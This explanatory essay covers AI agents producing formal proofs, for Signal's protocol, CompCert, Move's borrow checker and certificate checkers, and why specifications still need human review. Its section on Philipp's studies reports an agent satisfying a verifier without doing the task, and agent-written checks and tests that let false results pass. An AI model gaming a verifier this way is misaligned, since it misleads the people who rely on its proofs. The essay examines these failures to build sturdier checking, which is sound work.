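AI agents have already reduced the labor that verification takes. The programming language Move has a borrow checker, which prevents programs from misusing references to data. According to Lean's slides, verifying the checker took 27 working days with AI help, against an estimated five to six months without. The people who did the work made that estimate, and nobody repeated the project without AI to test it.

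*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents wrote Lean proofs about cryptographic Rust code at an average cost of a few dollars per line of code, with large differences between algorithms and between models. At three dollars a line, verifying a program as long as seL4 would cost about $26,000, though an operating system may well be harder to verify than a cipher. The agents' proofs were wordier than people's, but more than half of the proof text was in proofs of under 100 lines. The xv6 proof is an extreme case, with about 240 lines of Rocq for each line of the operating system. Length matters less when the prover's kernel checks the proof instead of a person, although long proofs take more time to check and repair.

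Agents can also translate existing proofs from one prover to another. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one person directing several agents translated CompCert and its proof from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The original work took years, but its developers had to invent the proof, so the two times are not directly comparable. Translation also introduces the risk that an agent will get a definition wrong and other agents will build on it, spreading the mistake into further definitions and proofs. Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Testing the translated compiler with Csmith would be one way to look for such mistakes without relying on the translated definitions.

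### Signal's encryption, down to the binary

The largest AI-written proof about widely used software concerns the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents at Google DeepMind had verified the protocol's core protections down to machine instructions. The system, AlphaProof Code, combines several language models with human experts.

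The proof is about libsignal, the library that the Signal app uses, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the order of the work. Agents first defined in Lean what each processor instruction does, how registers and memory behave, and how a Linux process runs. The team and its agents then wrote specifications for the cryptography, and about 1.2 million lines of Lean reasoning about the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines show that the instructions in the compiled file do what the specifications require. As in the xv6 proof, the compiler therefore drops out of the trusted base. (The short description attached to DeepMind's announcement gives a lower total, "over three million lines".)

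According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts had two tasks. They reviewed every specification and gave a second look to the 1% of the code that the agents had flagged after auditing the finished proof. If that means 1% of all the Lean text, it is about 65,000 lines. Because the agents chose that 1%, an odd definition they missed could have escaped this second review. The whole verification took four weeks.

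Libnanews' *Signal* gives the most detail on what the theorems cover. They deal with PQXDH, which lets two people agree on a secret even if one is offline, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys so that a stolen key exposes only part of a conversation. The properties proved are confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain thefts of secrets. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that readers have to trust. The lowest-level cryptographic routines appear only as contracts and assumptions, so if one broke its contract, the guarantee would fail even though every theorem would still be valid.

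DeepMind's team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that each altered version was insecure. This is a good test of the specifications, since one that was too weak would have let the faulty versions pass. But two known bugs cannot show how well the specifications would catch a kind of flaw nobody has thought of. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the verification found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered.

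Kohli and Chaudhuri call this the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of such a widely used protocol. Earlier work qualifies that claim slightly. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about newer parts of Signal's code that run automatically whenever an engineer changes the code and flag changes that could make the program crash. Those proofs cover only the core of one component, so DeepMind's result goes much further. Such work gave DeepMind a head start, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which relays a report in Wired. DeepMind has not published the cost of the computation, so outsiders cannot tell whether a smaller organisation could afford to do the same.

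The proof does not cover the rest of the Signal app. If somebody added code to the app that copied messages after decryption, libsignal would still meet its specifications.

### Checkers that no person has read

Agents can also satisfy a verifier without doing the task. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that one agent did this when the checks were weak. In a later study, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, tried to build a process that would remain reliable even if agents did this. His agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs.

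The agents built checkers for certificates from three kinds of solver: SAT solvers; z3, which also handles arithmetic and other theories; and clingo, which solves search problems that users write as rules. Nearly every kind of certificate has two checkers, a slow one that Isabelle generates from a proved definition and a fast one in Rust. The Rust SAT checker was about as fast as the fastest unverified checker on one processor core and took 38% as long on eight.

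The agents verified the Rust checkers with Verus, which turns a program and its specification into many logical queries and accepts the program if z3 reports that none of them has a solution. Verus normally accepts z3's results without checking them. Philipp's system instead obtained and checked a certificate for every query. It also used a program generated from Isabelle to confirm that Verus had produced the right query in its final translation step.

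All 3,726 queries from 20 programs passed. But 3,533 came from the three checkers, and the rest from small examples that Philipp or an agent had written, so, as Philipp himself says, the result is not an estimate of how well the system would do on other people's programs. In the broader clingo test, both checkers accepted 15,662 of the 15,693 runs that could produce certificates.

In the study, the formal meaning of Verus's internal language went through six reviews before a person approved it, and it failed four of them. The program that relied on it had reported complete success every time. In the early rounds, reviewers found errors in the definitions, including one that let in false axioms. In the fourth round, a reviewer wrote a file containing a specially chosen name, which two trusted programs split into words differently. One program confirmed that the query matched the source program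 and the other confirmed that the query had no solution, but they had read different queries, so the system certified a false claim. The fault was in how a trusted program read the file, outside the proved code, much like the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found in distributed systems.

These reviewers were also AI agents. Philipp calls them independent because they worked separately and did not see each other's output, but they mostly ran the same model and so could miss the same errors. They succeeded where the first agents' tests had failed because each had to produce a concrete counterexample, which anyone can check. Philipp's figures come from one project and don't measure how many false proofs such reviews would miss.

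Other checks by the agents failed in similar ways. If someone swapped two commands at the end of one early checker, it would still pass verification but print "verified" for every certificate it had rejected. The agents' own tests for one trusted parser missed 15 of 18 deliberate errors, three of which could have led to a false result. Philipp also planted defects throughout the system to see which would go undetected. The proved SAT checker rejected every false certificate, but the unverified tools that protected specifications and tests missed some of the planted defects until he had the tools repaired.

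Comparing the new checkers with existing tools turned up errors in those tools as well:

| Tool | Purpose | Error |
|---|---|---|
| drat-trim | Checks SAT certificates | Reads the number −010 as −8, and so accepts a false refutation |
| lrat-check | Checks SAT certificates | Accepts a final step whose hints lead to no contradiction |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | Checks SAT certificates | Accepts a step that draws a conclusion from a clause that is always true |
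| z3 | General solver | Reports no solution for a formula that the set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies |
| clasp | Solver inside clingo | Reports a best cost of (1, 2) when (1, −2) is possible |
| Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 | Solvers for computer arithmetic | Misread some definitions and give wrong answers |
| Sundance | Solver that produces proofs | Ignores some commands and correctly refutes a different problem |

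None of these tools had a proof of correctness, so the errors are not evidence against verified software. They matter to anyone who has put such a tool into a trusted base. A planner that relies on drat-trim to report "no plan within 20 steps" could in principle be wrong, though the case in the table needs an oddly written number. Abdulaziz and Kurz avoided this danger by using a verified checker. The Sundance error is subtler, because Philipp's verified checker also accepts the proof. The proof is valid, but for a different question from the one the user asked, so a checker has to read the original question directly.

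Philipp reported most of the errors on 18 November 2026. Three days later, clasp's developers had fixed both errors in clasp, and z3's developers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. Philipp also lists three known bugs in Verus that let it accept a function whose stated result is false. These bugs occur before the step that his system checks, so his system would certify the resulting queries. His checkers do not use the features involved, but other programs might.

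### Reading the specifications

DeepMind's researchers write that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications", according to Tom's Hardware. Lim and colleagues, who work on software libraries, likewise find that the difficulty is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. A library function may be correct only if the program that calls it follows certain rules, such as opening a file before reading it. Lim and colleagues use an agent to collect such rules from the code and its documentation. This saves labour, but a rule taken from code that contains a mistake may repeat the mistake.

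The errors that reviewers catch are often simple. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes a protocol definition, written by AI, in which two people computed a shared key from both of their secret strings. Neither had both strings, so nobody could have carried out the protocol. Lean accepted the definition because it was valid mathematics, and a person noticed the error because they knew what the protocol was for.

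Weak specifications are harder to notice. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports proofs that AI agents wrote about a C library for digital signatures. One theorem says that if the signing function returns successfully, its output is the signature that the mathematical definition prescribes. A function that ran forever would also satisfy this theorem, just as a sorting function that returns an empty list can satisfy a weak specification. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not show that the function finishes or that the signatures are secure. Philipp found a similar gap in his own SAT checker. Its specification requires every accepted certificate to be right, so a checker with a hidden switch that made it reject good certificates would still satisfy it. To close the gap, someone would have to require completeness as well.

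Even published standards need this kind of reading. Philipp's agents found a misplaced parenthesis in the standard that defines z3's input language, and a passage that, read literally, gives a different result from z3 on 12,867 inputs. In both cases somebody had to decide what the standard's writers meant.

A specification can also be correct without describing the program that runs. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a given reply, exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not promise that the three agree. The repository includes a visual guide to the Lean statements because people have to compare them by hand.

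AI agents can help with this work by searching for counterexamples, reintroducing old bugs, and proving sanity checks like those that Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote for their definition of a plan. These methods test a specification against something people already know, such as a past bug or an older definition, so they don't work where people have no such knowledge. According to Xataka, Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that he does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, since it would then be sitting exams it had set for itself.

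How much people must still read to know what a proof guarantees depends on the subject. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared full confidence the next day. The hypothesis fits in a sentence, and mathematicians have agreed on what it says for more than a century. The Signal proof is less than half as long, but readers must judge about 26,000 lines to know what it guarantees. Agents have made it inexpensive to produce millions of lines of proof, but judging those 26,000 still takes the time of people who understand cryptography, processors and what Signal's users need.
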